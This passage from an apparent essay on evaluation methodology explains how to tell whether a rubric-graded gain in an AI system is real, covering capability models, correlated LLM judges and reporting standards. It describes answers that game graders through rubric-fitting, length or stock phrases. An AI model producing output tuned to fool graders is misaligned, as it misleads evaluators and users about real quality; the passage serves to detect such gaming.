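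The last 4 points don't measure quality either. The second grader and the new rubric have errors of their own, a point on one rubric may not equal a point on the other, and the interval includes zero. The company also can't convert a win rate into points. A prompt that made 48% of answers much better and 52% slightly worse would lose most comparisons but still raise average quality.

Other combinations of results suggest different explanations.

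| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The paired interval includes zero | Luck, or too few questions to tell |
| The gain nearly disappears with an accurate second grader | The first grader over-credits the new answers |
| The gain survives a second grader but shrinks under a new rubric, and graders without a rubric have no preference | A fit to the first rubric |
| The gain survives a second grader, but graders without a rubric prefer the old answers | The rubric omits something that got worse |
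| The gain appears on the tuning questions but not on new topics | Memorized content, or a prompt that won by luck |
| A control prompt earns most of the gain | Length, layout or stock phrases |
| The rubric score barely moves, but graders without a rubric clearly prefer the new answers | A real improvement that the rubric undercounts |
| The gain survives new graders, rubrics and topics but not other kinds of task | A real but narrow improvement |
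| The gain survives everything except a large trial with users | Graders and rubrics share a blind spot, or users need something other than better answers |

### Checking a claim of general capability

Developers often claim that a model has improved more broadly when its score rises on one task. For example, if a model improves on a set of logic puzzles, they may say that it has become better at reasoning. If so, it should also improve on other tests of reasoning. Kearns developed a statistical model that makes such predictions explicit.

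Kearns used OpenLLM Leaderboard scores for 4,395 open models on the same 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as tracking shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Part of the reason was model size, and removing its effect lowered the correlation to 0.48.

Kearns first adjusts each score for guessing and puts it on a scale without upper or lower limits. If B is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would get right, the adjusted score is proportional to log[(B − g) / (1 − B)], plus a constant for the task. The structured capabilities model then has two layers:

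adjusted score on a task = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λ₅c₅ + task-specific error

capability c_k = w_k × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Each c is a capability that is not observed directly. The loading λ is how strongly a task depends on that capability, and w is how strongly the capability grows with model size. All of these are estimated from the table of scores.

Two older approaches are psychologists' factor models and computer scientists' "observational scaling laws." The factor models allow for task-specific error but ignore model size. The scaling laws include model size, but they summarize the scores with a method that doesn't allow for task-specific error.

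When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. Other researchers had interpreted such a factor as a general ability, but Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. In the structured factor model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on tasks like counting objects, the second on tasks like sarcasm and causal judgment, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

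Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task that was not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, Kearns fitted the method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

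The structured model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error wasn't significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, on sequences of events. Pairing the published errors by task lowers p to about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. There is fairly good evidence that benchmarks can predict one another better than size alone can, but only weak evidence that the structured model is better than the observational scaling law, its closest alternative.

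A developer could use the loadings to check a claim that a capability has improved. If three tasks depend on that capability with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a one-unit rise in the capability should raise their adjusted scores by about those amounts. If the scores rise by 0.8, 0.1 and 0 instead, the improvement is probably specific to the first task.

This reasoning assumes that loadings estimated from differences between models also apply when a developer changes one model, which Kearns didn't test. Training for one task can break the usual relationship between tasks. Many of the 4,395 models were probably also variations on a few popular ones, so they provide less independent information than 4,395 separately developed models would. Kearns describes the work as exploratory and observational, and BIG-Bench Hard's multiple-choice puzzles differ greatly from the open-ended advice that rubrics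 usually grade. For a medical claim, a comparison with real patient cases is more practical. Alaa and colleagues made one for MedQA and want hospital systems to evaluate benchmarks this way.

### When the tests raise a false alarm

A real gain can fail some of these tests. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 17% chance of passing all eight. An evaluator who treats every failure as proof of gaming will reject many good changes.

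Reference graders may all be wrong in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges provide is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the three most strongly correlated pairs all crossed company lines.

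If graders of long answers are as correlated as the models in Kohli's study, a panel of three provides only about 1.7 independent votes. All three models might reject correct advice because they learned the same outdated guideline. Kohli's task was classification, where people often disagree about the right label, so the figures may not apply exactly to rubrics. Still, a small sample of expert verdicts is probably more useful than several additional models.

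A gain that disappears under a new rubric may also be real, because the new rubric may be worse than the old one. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for one trained on rubrics written with them. Rubrics written by experts can also be weak, and those in *JudgmentBench* recovered the intended order poorly. In *CriterAlign* (2026), scoring two pieces of code separately against criteria and comparing the totals predicted people's preferences only 47.5% to 49.6% of the time, about as well as guessing. Comparing the two pieces directly on each criterion predicted them 61.8% of the time.

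A gain can also be real but narrow. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a model on rubrics drawn from scientific documents. The model improved most on GPQA's science questions and less on two collections of math problems. We shouldn't expect science training to help equally with math, so the smaller gain there doesn't count against the larger one. Likewise, a chatbot's gain can be real even if it improves only at explaining missed doses, but the company should claim only that improvement.

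### What a report of a gain should disclose

Readers can apply few of these tests to a published result without knowing how the developer produced it. Anand examined 227 papers that used LLM judges to compare systems.

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
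| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which judges saw the answers | 15.9% |

Models extracted these figures from the papers, and the figure for uncertainty is especially rough, since a second coding method put it as high as 67%. The low figures for repetition and order are more worrying, because a paper can report either in one sentence. Ayyagari proposes at least five runs per judge, results from more than one judge, and a statement of which neighboring ranks the data can't separate.

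For a claim that a new prompt or model is better, a report should also include:

- the full rubric with its weights, the grading prompt, and who wrote them
- whether the people or programs doing the tuning could see the rubric, the grader's verdicts or the test questions
- how many versions the developer tried and how it chose the winner
- the paired gain with its interval, a breakdown by criterion, and average answer length before and after
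- the results with other graders and rubrics, without a rubric and on held-out tasks, including the unfavorable ones

In the invented case, the company wrote new instructions after studying mistakes on 200 questions. The instructions raised the score on those questions by 15 points under the company's own rubric (95% interval 11 to 19) and by 11 points with a different grader. Under a pharmacist's independent rubric, the gain was 4 points (−0.2 to 8.2), and graders without a rubric preferred the new answers 48% of the time (41% to 55%). The new answers were 70% longer, and the company hasn't tested whether they help users make safer choices.
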